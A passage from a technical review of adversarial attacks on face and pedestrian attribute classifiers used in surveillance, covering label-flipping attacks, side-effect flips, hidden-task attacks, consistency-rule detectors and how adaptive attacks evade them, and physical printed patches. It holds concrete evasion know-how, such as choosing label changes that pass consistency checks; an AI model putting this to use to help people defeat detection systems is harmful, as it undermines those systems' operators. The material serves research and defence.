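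Among the face attributes, the size of the area involved does not predict well which ones flip easily. "Young" depends on the whole face and "Big Nose" on a small part of it, but both flipped easily. Hair and necklace attributes also differ in area, yet both were hard to flip on the separate networks. In principle, area should matter under an L-infinity bound, because an attribute predicted from many pixels gives the attacker more places to make small changes. But a network may also use pixels far from the object, such as makeup or hairstyle when it predicts a necklace. Researchers attacking a surveillance model should therefore measure which pixels have large gradients instead of assuming that a "shoes" label depends only on the feet.

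The effect of an attribute's rarity is harder to assess because published flip rates combine attacks that add an attribute with attacks that remove it. If few people wear hats, nearly all the correct labels for that attribute are "no hat", so the average mostly measures how easily an attack can add a hat. It is a poor measure of how easily an attacker could hide a real one, which is usually what matters when someone wants to evade a search. Reporting separate rates for adding and removing each attribute would solve this problem. Researchers would also need to compare attributes at the same perturbation size and confirm that the attack succeeds when the size limit is removed.

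### Errors that a small change can correct

FFA can also flip a wrong label to the correct one. Rozsa and colleagues call a misclassified image a natural adversarial image if a small perturbation, again with a PASS of at least 0.95, makes the network classify it correctly. No attacker has altered such an image.

These images turned out to be common, and wrong labels flipped more often than right ones on every type of network.

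| Networks | Wrong labels out of 40,000 | Wrong labels corrected, line search | Correct labels flipped, line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, Euclidean | 3,790 | 72.6% | 36.6% |
| MOON | 2,712 | 95.0% | 44.0% |
| Separate, softmax | 2,892 | 89.0% | 57.2% |

Rozsa and colleagues found this astonishing, but margins could explain it simply. A network is often unsure when it makes a mistake, so wrong scores tend to lie closer to the threshold than correct ones. The finding is the best evidence in the two papers, though indirect, that margin affects fragility.

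Further training corrected fewer of these errors than the researchers expected. After two passes through the training data, the separate Euclidean networks had 2,918 errors that line-search FFA could correct. After training converged, line-search FFA could still correct 1,639 of these errors. The networks now classified 1,048 of the other 1,279 correctly. Some of the persistent errors may reflect doubtful labels, since annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a nose is big or a person is attractive.

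Natural adversarial images also affect what accuracy means after an attack. FFA ignores the true label, so it corrects some of the network's existing mistakes as well as causing new ones. If it flipped all 40,000 predicted labels on the separate networks, accuracy would fall from 90.5% to 9.5%, not to zero. The number of changed labels therefore measures such an attack better than the drop in accuracy.

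### Hard to recognise is not the same as easy to attack

Some pedestrian attributes are hard for a model to recognize even without an attack. Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured this for a standard ResNet model on three versions of the RAP dataset in *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*. The figures below are for RAPzs, in which no person appears in both the training and test sets.

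| Attribute | Test images with it | mA | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | 727 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Long hair | 1,217 | 92.5 | 88.8 |
| Glasses | 450 | 86.6 | 76.9 |
| Hat | 73 | 86.2 | 77.4 |
| Backpack | 95 | 73.5 | 55.9 |
| Sweater | 673 | 66.9 | 41.7 |
| Heavy build ("BodyFat") | 766 | 59.9 | 32.4 |
| Paper bag | 54 | 53.4 | 9.3 |

(The F1 here pools the images for one attribute, so it is not the per-person F1 of the attack results.)

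Rarity does not fully explain the difficulty. Hats are ten times rarer than heavy build in the test images, but the model recognises them much better. A hat has a distinctive shape in a predictable place, while the boundary between a normal and a heavy build is vague, and loose clothing can hide a person's build. Alonso and colleagues also found plainly wrong labels in the datasets, which limit the scores any model can reach.

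Their experiments with synthetic training images suggest that rarity hurts recognition of some attributes but not others. They used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate extra images of pedestrians with rare attributes. Adding three synthetic images for every real one raised the F1 for paper bags on RAPzs from 9.3% to 33.3%. For short skirts, adding synthetic images never improved on the original 51.3%. Attacking the models trained with and without the synthetic images would directly test whether rarity also makes an attribute easier to attack.

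Clean scores like these do not measure fragility. Suppose an attack makes the model predict "no" for both hats and paper bags on every image. The mA for hats would fall by 36 points, from 86.2% to 50%, and the mA for paper bags by only 3.4. The drops would differ because the model had detected 53 of the 73 hats before the attack but only four of the 54 paper bags. The large drop for hats would not show how small a perturbation was enough to make the model miss a hat.

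The face experiments show the same pattern. The softmax and Euclidean networks were almost equally accurate, but their flip rates differed by nearly 19 points. On UTKFace, gender was slightly easier to recognise than age but lost more accuracy under attack. A useful test would therefore start from labels that the model gets right and record the smallest perturbation that flips each one. It would also report clean accuracy, because a label that is usually wrong has little value to an operator even if no one can attack it.

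### Labels that flip along with the target

FFA targets one attribute without constraining the others, so it shows which other labels change as a side effect. Rozsa and colleagues counted how often successful attacks on each attribute also changed each of the others.

On MOON, attacks on "Goatee", "Mustache" and "Sideburns" each flipped "No Beard" in more than 70% of cases. Attacks on "No Beard" did not flip those three labels at a similar rate. Attacks on "Blurry", "Chubby", "Double Chin", "Receding Hairline" and "Young" flipped "Attractive" more than half the time. "Big Nose" often flipped under attacks on "Bald", "Chubby", "Double Chin", "Gray Hair" or "Receding Hairline". In one example, a perturbation that removed "Wearing Lipstick" from a woman's labels also removed "Heavy Makeup" and "Attractive". But "Bald", "Blurry", "Pale Skin", "Wearing Hat" and "Wearing Necktie" stayed the same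 whichever other attribute was attacked.

The one-way effect on "No Beard" makes sense given what the labels mean. Adding a goatee should cancel "No Beard" because a goatee is a kind of beard, but cancelling "No Beard" does not require a goatee, since a man can have a different kind of beard.

Geometry can produce the same pattern. In the linear model, an attack on one label also flips a second if their gradients are aligned and the second needs a sufficiently smaller perturbation. This therefore cannot happen in both directions for the same image. If adding a goatee prediction takes a large perturbation and removing "No Beard" takes a small one, an attack that adds the goatee can also remove "No Beard", but not the reverse.

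Unintended flips were much rarer among the separate networks. The researchers made each perturbation on one attribute's network and tested it on the other 39. Most changed no other attribute. The clearest exception was again the attack on "Goatee", which flipped "No Beard" in 26% of cases. Attacks on several attributes, including "Chubby" and "Young", also affected "Attractive".

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that MOON learned the correlations between attributes much better because it was trained on them jointly. However, the comparison is not quite equal. In MOON, the perturbation acts on layers that both attributes share, while with separate networks it must transfer to a network it wasn't made for. Its effect should therefore spread less between separate networks, even if each has learned the same associations.

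The size of the perturbation matters as well. FFA stops as soon as the target attribute flips, whereas Belavadi and colleagues let PGD run for 200 steps within a fixed bound. Their networks were also separate, but the side effects were considerable. On CelebA, an L2 attack on gender lowered accuracy for age from 85.7% to 64.1% and for glasses from 98.7% to 88.4%. Under the much larger L-infinity bound, age fell to 40.8% and glasses to 50.5%. All the networks started from a pre-trained ResNet50, which may have helped the noise transfer. Under the larger bound, the noise may also have degraded the image itself, and they report no test with random noise of equal strength that could rule this out.

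One of the MOON results seems to contradict this. Iterative FFA generally makes less visible changes than line search, but it flipped related attributes more often. However, the two attacks succeeded on different sets of labels. Line search flipped only 44.0% of the correct labels, presumably the easier ones, while iterative FFA also flipped labels that were further from their thresholds. In the linear model, flipping a label that needs a larger perturbation is more likely to flip a related label too.

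Like MOON, surveillance models share an encoder across attributes, so flipping "female" could also change "long hair" or "skirt". The percentages measured on faces do not apply to surveillance images, because they depend on which attributes the dataset lists and how often those attributes occur together.

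## Selective attacks and consistency between attributes

An attack that changes some labels and leaves others alone can produce a description that no real person could fit. An operator might notice this, or software might reject the image automatically. How often either would happen depends on how the description is wrong.

### Impossible, unusual and false descriptions

A consistency rule is a statement about labels that holds for everyone because of what the labels mean, such as "nobody is both under 18 and over 60". Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of attribute vectors that obey all the rules. A predicted vector $\hat y$ is consistent if $\hat y\in\mathcal V$, and correct only if it equals the true vector $y$. A consistent prediction can still be wrong, because $\mathcal V$ normally contains many vectors other than $y$.

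If a model reports a 35-year-old woman as both "18 to 60" and "over 60", the description is impossible, and software can detect the error without looking at the image. A description with no age band is also impossible if the bands cover every age.

Suppose instead that the model labels her as wearing a padded coat with short sleeves. This combination is unusual but possible, so a system that rejected it would also reject correct labels for the few people who wear such coats.

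If the model reports a man of 35 in the same clothes with no backpack, the description is plausible but false. Many real people fit it, so no rule about labels can expose the error.

Models can output impossible descriptions because each attribute has its own sigmoid. A softmax function would divide a total probability of 1 among the three age bands, so at most one could exceed 0.5. Separate sigmoids can give the bands probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, or put all three below 0.5. Liu and colleagues used an attack to make a model report every object at once. If the same attack worked on a person model, that model would report every age band.

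An attacker who ignores consistency may reach an impossible description before a consistent one. In the linear model, suppose that the logit gradients of "18 to 60" and "over 60" have a cosine of −0.8 because the model has learned that the two labels exclude each other. Removing one label and adding the other then require similar changes to the image. If both margins equal $m$, a perturbation of length $1.00m$ adds "over 60" without removing "18 to 60", which gives the person two incompatible ages. Changing both labels requires a length of $1.05m$, which is 5% more, or 41% more if the gradients are orthogonal. With a cosine of −0.8, no extra length is needed if the margin of "18 to 60" is less than 0.8 times that of "over 60", because the perturbation that adds the new label also removes the old one.

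### Changing some labels and preserving others

Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, developed a selective attack to protect privacy. Their user chooses which facial attributes to hide from a classifier and which to preserve, and may leave the rest free to change. Like ML-CW, the method adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack. If $I$ is the original image and $T$ the altered one, it looks for

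$$\min_T\ \|T-I\|_2^2+\sum_{U}\max\big(-c,\ p_U^{\text{other}}(T)-p_U^{\text{target}}(T)\big).$$

The sum covers every attribute $U$ that the user wants to hide or preserve. The target is a wrong class for a hidden attribute and the class that the model already predicts for a preserved one. $p_U^{\text{other}}$ is the highest probability among the remaining classes. The constant $c$ sets how far the target class's probability must exceed $p_U^{\text{other}}$ before the attribute stops contributing to the sum. With $c=0.1$, the target class of a yes/no attribute must reach a probability of 0.55.

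The attack penalises L2 distance instead of setting a fixed bound on it, so it can use a larger perturbation when a smaller one would fail. Chhabra and colleagues ran 10,000 optimisation steps with white-box access to an attribute classifier built on VGGFace, a face recognition network. They tested the attack on CelebA's 19,962 test images, changing gender, "Smiling" and "Attractive" together.

| True label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
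|---|---|---|
| Male | 87.70% | 3.89% |
| Not male | 80.36% | 0% |
| Smiling | 64.59% | 0.02% |
| Not smiling | 75.34% | 0.10% |
| Attractive | 89.31% | 0.28% |
| Not attractive | 71.59% | 0.41% |

The attack lowers mA for the three attributes, averaged as in the surveillance benchmarks, from 78.1% to 0.8%. The universal noise tested on surveillance images did not lower mA far below 50%, but this attack computes separate noise for each image.

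The figures after the attack seem to count the classifier's existing mistakes as successes for the attack. Chhabra and colleagues altered only images that the classifier got right, but on MUCT, another face dataset, they report that all 1,828 images of men were misclassified afterwards, including 87 that were already misclassified before the attack. This makes little difference for "Attractive", where the classifier was usually right, but more for "Smiling", where it had already missed 35% of the smiles.

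Another test changed the same three attributes while preserving "Heavy Makeup" and "High Cheekbones". Chhabra and colleagues show the results only as histograms of the classifier's scores. The scores for the three changed attributes swap sides, while the scores for the two preserved ones keep roughly the same distribution. Without accuracies for the preserved attributes, it is unclear how many of their labels changed, because flips in opposite directions can leave a histogram looking the same.

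Keeping one label fixed while changing another can also make a description less believable. If the attack changes a woman's gender label but preserves "Heavy Makeup", the model labels her as a man with heavy makeup. This combination is possible but unusual, and an operator might look twice. An attacker who wants to avoid attention would do better to let the makeup label change too.

Chhabra and colleagues also added a term that keeps the features used for face recognition close to their original values. Their attack flipped the predicted gender while face recognition worked almost as well as before, even with a recognition network the attack had not used. A surveillance system could similarly keep matching a person across cameras while getting their attributes wrong, but the face results do not show how large a perturbation this would take on a small, blurred crop.

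### Attacking a label the attacker cannot see

A selective attack normally needs the model's score for the label it changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike et al., 2024) describes an attack that does not. In one of the paper's scenarios, an entrance gate openly recognises faces and secretly estimates each visitor's gender and age. The attacker has the shared encoder, perhaps because the developer used a public one, and can use the classifiers for the visible tasks, but does not have the hidden task's classifier or any images labelled for that task.

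The attack relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an ability when further training leaves it out. It has three steps:

1. Copy the encoder $B$ and train the copy further on the visible tasks only, with their classifiers frozen. The copy, $B'$, gradually loses features that only the hidden task needs.
2. Run the image $x$ through both encoders and record the features $B(x)$ and $B'(x)$.
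3. Find a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the original encoder produce the copy's features, by minimising $\|B(x+\delta)-B'(x)\|_2$.

The hidden classifier then receives features that lack much of the information it needs, while the visible classifiers still receive suitable features.

Some tasks are hard to forget, so Zhe and colleagues also built an extended version. It takes the change caused by forgetting, $\Delta=B'(x)-B(x)$, and exaggerates it:

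$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|B(x+\delta)-\big(B(x)+\beta\Delta\big)\big\|_2+\gamma L_{\text{visible}}.$$

Setting $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$ gives the basic attack. The last term penalises errors on the visible tasks.

They tested both versions on two ResNet-18 models, one for five CelebA attributes and one for three clothing attributes from DeepFashion, a dataset of fashion photographs. Garment category and sleeve length have three classes each, and neckline has four. The bound was $\epsilon=8$ on the 0-to-255 colour scale. They hid each attribute in turn. The table gives accuracy on the hidden attribute, then average accuracy on the visible ones, with $\beta=20$ and $\gamma=1$ for the extended attack.

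| Hidden attribute | No attack (hidden only) | Basic | Extended | Extended, black-box visible classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.7 | 89.2 / 98.2 | 37.4 / 99.8 | 49.5 / 100.0 |
| Wavy hair | 81.2 | 69.3 / 86.0 | 23.7 / 99.8 | 35.6 / 99.8 |
| Lipstick | 93.0 | 88.3 / 93.7 | 38.6 / 99.8 | 46.7 / 99.9 |
| Smiling | 92.1 | 49.2 / 93.6 | 30.6 / 99.8 | 22.9 / 100.0 |
| Black hair | 88.2 | 89.0 / 89.5 | 41.7 / 99.7 | 56.9 / 99.7 |
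| Garment category | 81.8 | 49.2 / 91.1 | 18.9 / 93.2 | 17.0 / 91.6 |
| Sleeve length | 85.7 | 62.9 / 99.6 | 17.7 / 96.0 | 16.9 / 93.5 |
| Neckline | 70.9 | 64.7 / 95.4 | 29.3 / 97.3 | 28.9 / 95.5 |

(Zhe and colleagues call the first attribute "Male" in one place and "Makeup" in another.)

The basic attack nearly halves accuracy on "Smiling" but hardly affects lipstick and has no effect on black hair. Zhe and colleagues found that the copied encoder had lost much more information about smiling than about lipstick. The extended attack works on every attribute and, with white-box access to the visible classifiers, lowers accuracy on all five facial attributes to below 50%, so it reverses many labels instead of just making them uncertain. An older attack, which moves the shared features as far as possible from their original values, left accuracy on the five attributes between 56% and 74% and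 cannot target a single attribute.

Accuracy on the visible attributes is suspiciously high under the extended attack. When "Male" is hidden, the other four average 99.8%, compared with 88.6% without an attack. Zhe and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra data used to train the copy. They used the same tenth of the dataset to train the copy and to make the altered images, so the copy had apparently already learned the correct visible labels for the images under attack. The extended attack also optimises for those labels directly. Its side effects could be greater on new images without known labels.

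The penalty on visible errors matters most for clothing. With $\beta=10$ and no penalty, hiding the garment category lowered accuracy on sleeves and necklines to 36.2%. With $\beta=20$ and the penalty, that accuracy was 93.2%, while accuracy on the hidden category was still only 18.9%.

PromptPAR partly fits the conditions for this attack, because its encoders are public and frozen and only its small trained parts need to be secret. However, Zhe and colleagues used an encoder that had been trained for the hidden task along with the others. PromptPAR's CLIP encoders were trained on general image-text pairs, and it is uncertain whether training a copy on some pedestrian attributes would make it forget the rest.

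### Rejecting images whose labels break the rules

If attacks often produce impossible descriptions, a system can use the rules as a detector. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, convert each rule into a penalty calculated from the model's probabilities:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A and B together imply C | $p_Ap_B(1-p_C)$ |
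| A and B exclude each other | $p_Ap_B$ |
| At least one of A, B and C holds | $(1-p_A)(1-p_B)(1-p_C)$ |

The system weights the penalty for each rule, adds them up, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Two mutually exclusive age bands with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 contribute 0.72, whereas probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03 contribute about 0.03. If both probabilities are 0.45, they contribute about 0.20 even though the model outputs neither label, so the check also penalizes some ambiguous predictions that a test of the final labels would treat differently.

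The same penalties can be added to the training loss to teach the model to follow the rules on unlabeled images. Melacci and colleagues set $\tau$ to reject about 10% of ordinary validation images. The check needs no examples of attacks and very little computation.

They tested it on three sets of photographs. One of them, ANIMALS, has 33 labels: seven species and 26 more general properties, linked by rules such as "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird". Their attack, MKA, repeatedly picks the labels closest to their thresholds and pushes them across. It can also add the rule penalty to its objective, which makes it an adaptive attack. The table gives accuracy on the species under an L2 bound of 0.5. APGD-CE is a standard strong attack that ignores the rules.

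| Classifier | No attack | MKA transferred from another model, ignoring the rules | MKA with white-box access, using the rules | APGD-CE with white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.6 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, with rejection | 92.7 | 88.9 | 39.3 | 36.8 |
| Trained on the rules | 99.1 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 51.1 |
| Trained on the rules, with rejection | 93.2 | 98.3 | 60.7 | 66.6 |

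Rejecting an image counts as correct if the image was attacked and wrong otherwise. This is why the best classifier scores higher under the transferred attack than without an attack. False alarms lower its score on unaltered images by six points.

The adaptive attack lowers the best classifier's score from 98.3% to 60.7%, meaning that 39% of the attacked images are accepted with the wrong species. Melacci and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an albatross. The attack first changes the prediction to ostrich, which breaks several rules and raises the penalty above the threshold. It then adjusts the other labels until they fit an ostrich, and the penalty falls back below the threshold.

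The drop to 60.7% overstates the value of knowing the rules, because the adaptive attacker also has the model's gradients and the other attacker does not. APGD-CE, which has the gradients but not the rules, lowers the figure to 66.6%. Against the ordinary classifier with rejection, it does slightly more damage than the adaptive attack. APGD-CE maximises the model's confidence in a wrong species, and the related labels sometimes change to match, much like the unintended flips on MOON.

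FAB-T, which looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong answer, left the best classifier at 99.8% even with white-box access. Its images lie just past the threshold, where the labels still contradict each other. Testing only with such minimal attacks would make the check look almost perfect.

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) cites the work of Melacci and colleagues as an example of a defence that an adaptive attack can break. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough perturbation always gets past their check. At the size they tested, though, rejection made the adaptive attack harder without stopping it, raising the score under attack from 31.7% to 60.7%.

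The results also depend on how tightly the rules constrain the labels. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, the rules mostly link each class to one of 20 broader groups. Rejection raised the score under the adaptive attack only from 31.4% to 37.6%. Attacked images often received a wrong class along with the group that class belongs to, which breaks no rule. One of the groups is "people", which contains "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". An attack can therefore avoid rejection by replacing "man" with "woman" and keeping "people".

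### Attacks that respect a label hierarchy

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, measured how often selective attacks break such rules. They arranged the labels of Pascal VOC and NUS-WIDE, another photograph collection, in a hierarchy taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For example, "bicycle" is below "wheeled vehicle", which is below "vehicle". The hierarchy increased the number of labels from 20 to 35 for VOC and from 80 to 116 for NUS-WIDE.

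Their check requires that whenever the model reports a parent label, it also reports at least one of the labels directly below it. They also print the condition that a parent must be absent if all its children are absent, but this is logically equivalent. As printed, the check catches an output that includes "vehicle" without any type of vehicle, but not one that includes "bicycle" without "vehicle", although they describe that as a sign of an attack too.

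The attacks removed one randomly chosen label from each image, under an L-infinity bound of 0.004, or about one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale. The simplest version lets all other labels change, and another tries to hold them all fixed. The consistent versions first identify which related labels must also change. To remove "bicycle", they also remove "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", unless another object in the image, such as a car, justifies keeping them.

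The results below are for a model with a separate binary classifier for each label. Of the three models they tested, this one is the closest to ordinary attribute recognition. "Detected" is the percentage of successful attacks that the check caught anywhere in the hierarchy, and "undetected success" is the percentage of all attacked images for which the attack succeeded and the check did not catch it.

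| Attack | VOC: success | VOC: detected | VOC: undetected success | NUS-WIDE: success | NUS-WIDE: detected | NUS-WIDE: undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the target | 99.8 | 42.6 | 57.2 | 100 | 79.5 | 20.5 |
| Flip the target, hold all others | 93.8 | 91.9 | 7.6 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 13.8 |
| Flip the target and its relatives | 97.1 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 99.5 | 63.5 | 36.3 |
| Flip the target and its relatives, hold the rest | 94.1 | 0 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 0 | 99.1 |

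An attack that tries to keep every other label unchanged is easy to detect, because "vehicle" remains after the label for the only vehicle is removed. An attack that also changes the related labels, but does not keep the rest unchanged, can still be detected. On VOC, a check limited to the labels around the target caught only 1.2% of these attacks, while a check of the whole hierarchy caught 43.9%, so most of the contradictions were side effects on labels elsewhere in the hierarchy. The last attack changes the related labels and keeps the rest unchanged, and the check never detected it.

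Mahmood and Elhamifar do not report how often the check rejects unaltered images. The detection rate of zero suggests that such rejections were rare, since an attack that holds unrelated labels fixed would normally preserve any existing contradictions.

Naive attacks produce inconsistent labels much more often in some experiments than in others. Against ML-GCN, a model that learns relations between labels, the attack that holds all other labels fixed succeeded undetected on 5.1% of VOC images in the 2022 paper. When Mahmood and Elhamifar tested this kind of attack again in 2024, with the same type of model and a perturbation bound of 0.01, 68.9% of the attacks succeeded with consistent labels. They do not discuss the difference, but the larger perturbation may have changed the parent labels that the attack was trying to hold fixed.

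Their improved attack, which keeps the total loss on unrelated labels constant, was successful and consistent on 99.4% of the same images. It still flipped 2.7% of the unrelated labels, compared with 4.9% for the simplest attack. An attack can therefore satisfy every consistency rule and still change labels it was not meant to change.

All these attacks compute noise separately for each image. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) instead combines patterns for single labels into universal patterns for chosen sets of labels, so the computation grows linearly with the number of labels rather than exponentially. An attacker could use this method to target a label and those related to it with one fixed pattern.

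### Rules for age, gender, clothing and bags

Nobody appears to have published a test of a consistency check on pedestrian attributes. The likely strengths and weaknesses are easy to see, however, from a small example with 12 labels: "female"; "under 18", "18 to 60" and "over 60"; "short sleeves" and "long sleeves"; "trousers", "shorts" and "skirt"; "backpack", "handbag" and "no bag". A simple rule set might be:

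| Rule | When it fails for real people |
|---|---|
| Exactly one age band | Never, if the bands cover every age |
| Exactly one sleeve length | Sleeveless tops, hidden arms |
| Exactly one of trousers, shorts and skirt | A skirt over trousers, hidden legs |
| "No bag" exactly when there is neither a backpack nor a handbag | Suitcases and other bags |

There is no rule for gender, because it is a single yes/no label and either answer is possible for a person of any age in any of these clothes.

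The 12 labels have 4,096 combinations, of which $2\times3\times2\times3\times4=144$ obey the rules. A random vector would fail 96% of the time, but an attacker does not choose at random, and 143 of the 144 permitted vectors are wrong for any given person. The woman of 35 with long sleeves, trousers and a backpack could become any of the following:

| Predicted description | Labels changed | Result |
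|---|---|---|
| Woman, both 18 to 60 and over 60, long sleeves, trousers, backpack | 1 | Fails |
| Woman, 18 to 60, long sleeves, trousers, no bag label of any kind | 1 | Fails |
| Man, 18 to 60, long sleeves, trousers, backpack | 1 | Passes |
| Woman, 18 to 60, long sleeves, trousers, "no bag" | 2 | Passes |
| Man, 18 to 60, long sleeves, skirt, handbag | 5 | Passes, but unusual |
| Man, over 60, short sleeves, shorts, handbag | 9 | Passes |

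Nine labels in the last description are wrong, and the three correct ones all describe what she is not or is not wearing. An attack that changes gender alone needs no adjustment. To hide the backpack, the attacker must also add "no bag", but this is easy if the model has learned the connection between the two labels, as in the age example. If the dataset has no such label, removing "backpack" is enough.

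ASL-PAR swaps labels within each part of the body, so many of its intended descriptions would satisfy rules of this kind. But it chooses the replacements at random, so it could label someone as wearing both shorts and a skirt. Kong and colleagues did not check the predicted labels for such contradictions.

Stricter rules would catch more attacks but would also flag more ordinary people. The rule "anyone in a skirt is female" would expose the fifth description, but it would also reject every man who wears a kilt or whose robe the model labels as a skirt. Penalizing combinations by how rare they are has the same drawback, and an attacker can avoid the penalty by choosing common clothes.

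The rules need to be looser for poor images. Surveillance crops often show people partly hidden, so requiring a sleeve length or a lower garment would cause many false alarms. If the rules allow at most one label from each group, and "no bag" only excludes the two bags, the number of permitted vectors rises from 144 to 480. One of these vectors has no positive labels, so an attack that removes every positive label would pass.

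False alarms also limit how strict the threshold can be. A system that handles 100,000 crops a day and rejects 10% of unaltered ones, the rate Melacci and colleagues allowed, would send 10,000 for review daily even if nobody attacked it. Replacing the sigmoids for age with a softmax would prevent contradictory ages, but it would also remove a warning sign, since every attack on age would then produce a single, believable age band.

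Melacci and colleagues describe a design that might do more. The system predicts extra labels and includes them in the rules, but never shows them to users. A pedestrian system could publish "backpack" and secretly predict "shoulder straps". An attacker who does not know about the hidden label cannot add it to the objective. Zhe and colleagues showed that an attacker with the shared encoder can still disturb a hidden label, but their method does not let the attacker choose the label's new value, as the attacker would need to do to pass the check.

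## Physical trials and deployed systems

Someone who walks past a surveillance camera usually controls only what they wear and carry. The camera, the video encoder and the pedestrian detector all alter the picture before an attribute model receives it, so a perturbation that works in a stored image file may not work on the street.

### What happens to a pattern on the way to the model

The universal noise in the digital tests covers the whole input, so nobody can wear it. Kong and colleagues say that using it in the physical world would mean adjusting the camera equipment. Even that might not be enough, because the noise has to line up with the crop, which moves and changes size as the person walks, while a pattern on the lens stays fixed in the frame. The easiest place to add full-image noise is therefore in the software between the detector and the attribute model. An attacker with that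 access could also replace the image or edit the stored labels, but with noise, a reviewer who opens the crop sees nothing odd.

An attacker using a printed pattern needs no access to the system, but the pattern has to keep working as conditions change. *VFACamou* (2026) lists lighting, viewpoint, material and shape as the main difficulties, and notes that people are harder targets than rigid objects because their bodies and clothes deform. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour, and a shadow can change a pixel by far more than the ten colour steps allowed for the digital noise. Physical attacks therefore generally use strong patterns that a human might well notice.

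Distance limits how much of the pattern the camera records. If a person 170 cm tall holds an A4 sheet (21 by 30 cm) and is 100 pixels tall in the crop, the sheet covers about 12 by 18 pixels. In PETA's smallest crop, which is 39 pixels tall, it covers about 5 by 7. Enlarging that crop to a height of 224 pixels stretches the sheet to about 28 by 40, but only by interpolating between the roughly 35 pixels the camera recorded. In the digital patch test, the attacker could set all 900 pixels of the patch individually.

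Shrinking a large crop also removes detail. Halving its width and height replaces each block of four pixels with roughly their average, so noise that varies independently between pixels loses about half its typical strength. Compression discards fine detail too, which is probably why saving images as JPEGs partly undid the attacks of Song and colleagues. The physical trials below do not measure the effects of compression or resizing separately.

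### A printed patch and three people

Kong and colleagues printed their patch and photographed three people with and without it, from the front, back and side.

| Photographs | Number | mA | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 12 | 48.06 | 68.78 | 74.99 | 88.08 | 80.78 |
| With the patch | 127 | 45.58 | 57.72 | 66.95 | 79.13 | 72.30 |

F1 fell by 8.5 points, compared with 40 points for the digital patch on PETA. The smaller drop is consistent with the expectation that patterns are less effective in the physical world, but the images also differ in many other ways.

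An mA of 48% without the patch is below chance, yet an F1 of 81% means that the model described these people fairly well. The scoring probably explains the mismatch. If nobody in the photographs wears sandals, common scoring code records the accuracy on sandal wearers as zero, so the attribute can score at most 50%, however good the model is. The same happens with an attribute that everyone has.

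The published examples show the labels of three people, apparently from PETA's list of 35. In the photographs without the patch, only five attributes differ between them, so even a perfect model would have an mA of about 57%. With the patch, the labels for carried items also differ, which raises the maximum to 60%. The mA figures therefore cannot be compared with the usual chance level, or strictly with each other.

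The F1 comparison is more meaningful, but it depends on just 12 photographs without the patch. If one of them had scored 50% instead of 100%, the average would have been 4.2 points lower, half the reported effect. The 127 photographs with the patch are less informative than 127 photographs of different people would be, because they show the same three people.

Whatever is printed on it, a held sheet also changes the scene because it hides clothing and is a carried object. The annotators seem to have labeled it inconsistently. In the published examples, two people's labels change from carrying "nothing" to carrying "other" when they hold the sheet, but one man's label stays at "nothing". The model predicted "other" in both photographs of him with the sheet, which was reasonable but counts as an error.

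Each person in the examples has nine attributes. At the published precision and recall, the model correctly finds 7.9 of them without the patch and adds 2.6 false ones. With the patch, it finds 7.1 and adds 3.5. The patch therefore causes an average of about one more missed label and one more false label per photograph. Confusing "nothing" with "other" once per photograph would be enough to produce these errors, so a blank sheet might have had the same effect as the patch.

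Some errors are harder to attribute to the sheet of paper alone. Without the patch, the model correctly described the one woman in the examples as female, under 30 and long-haired. In both photographs with the patch, it described her as a man aged 30 to 45 wearing a hat. This suggests the printed pattern can affect labels for other parts of the body, although the researchers may have chosen these examples because they were striking.

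In one photograph with the patch, the model put a man in two age bands, which a consistency check would catch. But it also predicted both leather shoes and sneakers for a man without the patch, so a check with a rule for footwear would have rejected that ordinary photograph.

Kong and colleagues showed that predictions got worse when people held the printed patch, but they report no controls in which the same people held a blank sheet or a sheet with a harmless print. Without these controls, the trial does not show how much of the change came from the adversarial pattern.

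### Attacks on re-identification and detection

Researchers have run larger physical trials on other parts of surveillance systems. In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) printed patterns on clothing to stop a re-identification model from matching the wearer across cameras. They had white-box access to the model and report that rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches whose top result is the right person, fell from 87.9% to 27.1%.

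The first figure is the model's ordinary score on a dataset of 30 people, while the second comes from a different test, with five people standing at 14 positions roughly 5 to 10 metres from the camera. The published drops imply that the model always matched these five people when they wore no pattern. With the pattern, the match rates for the 14 positions average 25.7%, slightly below the stated 27.1%. Within this second test, the match rate therefore fell from 100% to about 26%.

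The attack's success varied widely with position. The model never found the right person at four of the positions, but it found them 80% of the time at another, nearly 9 metres away and 38 degrees to the side. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker results to distance and angle, which make the pattern harder for the camera to capture. When they added the patterns digitally to images they had not used to design them, rank-1 accuracy was only 4.2%, so printing and filming the patterns weakened the attack.

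The results also show that a small change in the features can upset a ranking. The average similarity score between images of the same person fell from about 0.84 to 0.69, which was usually enough to put someone else in first place. A second type of pattern, tested on another model, made the system match the wearer to a chosen person in 47.1% of searches.

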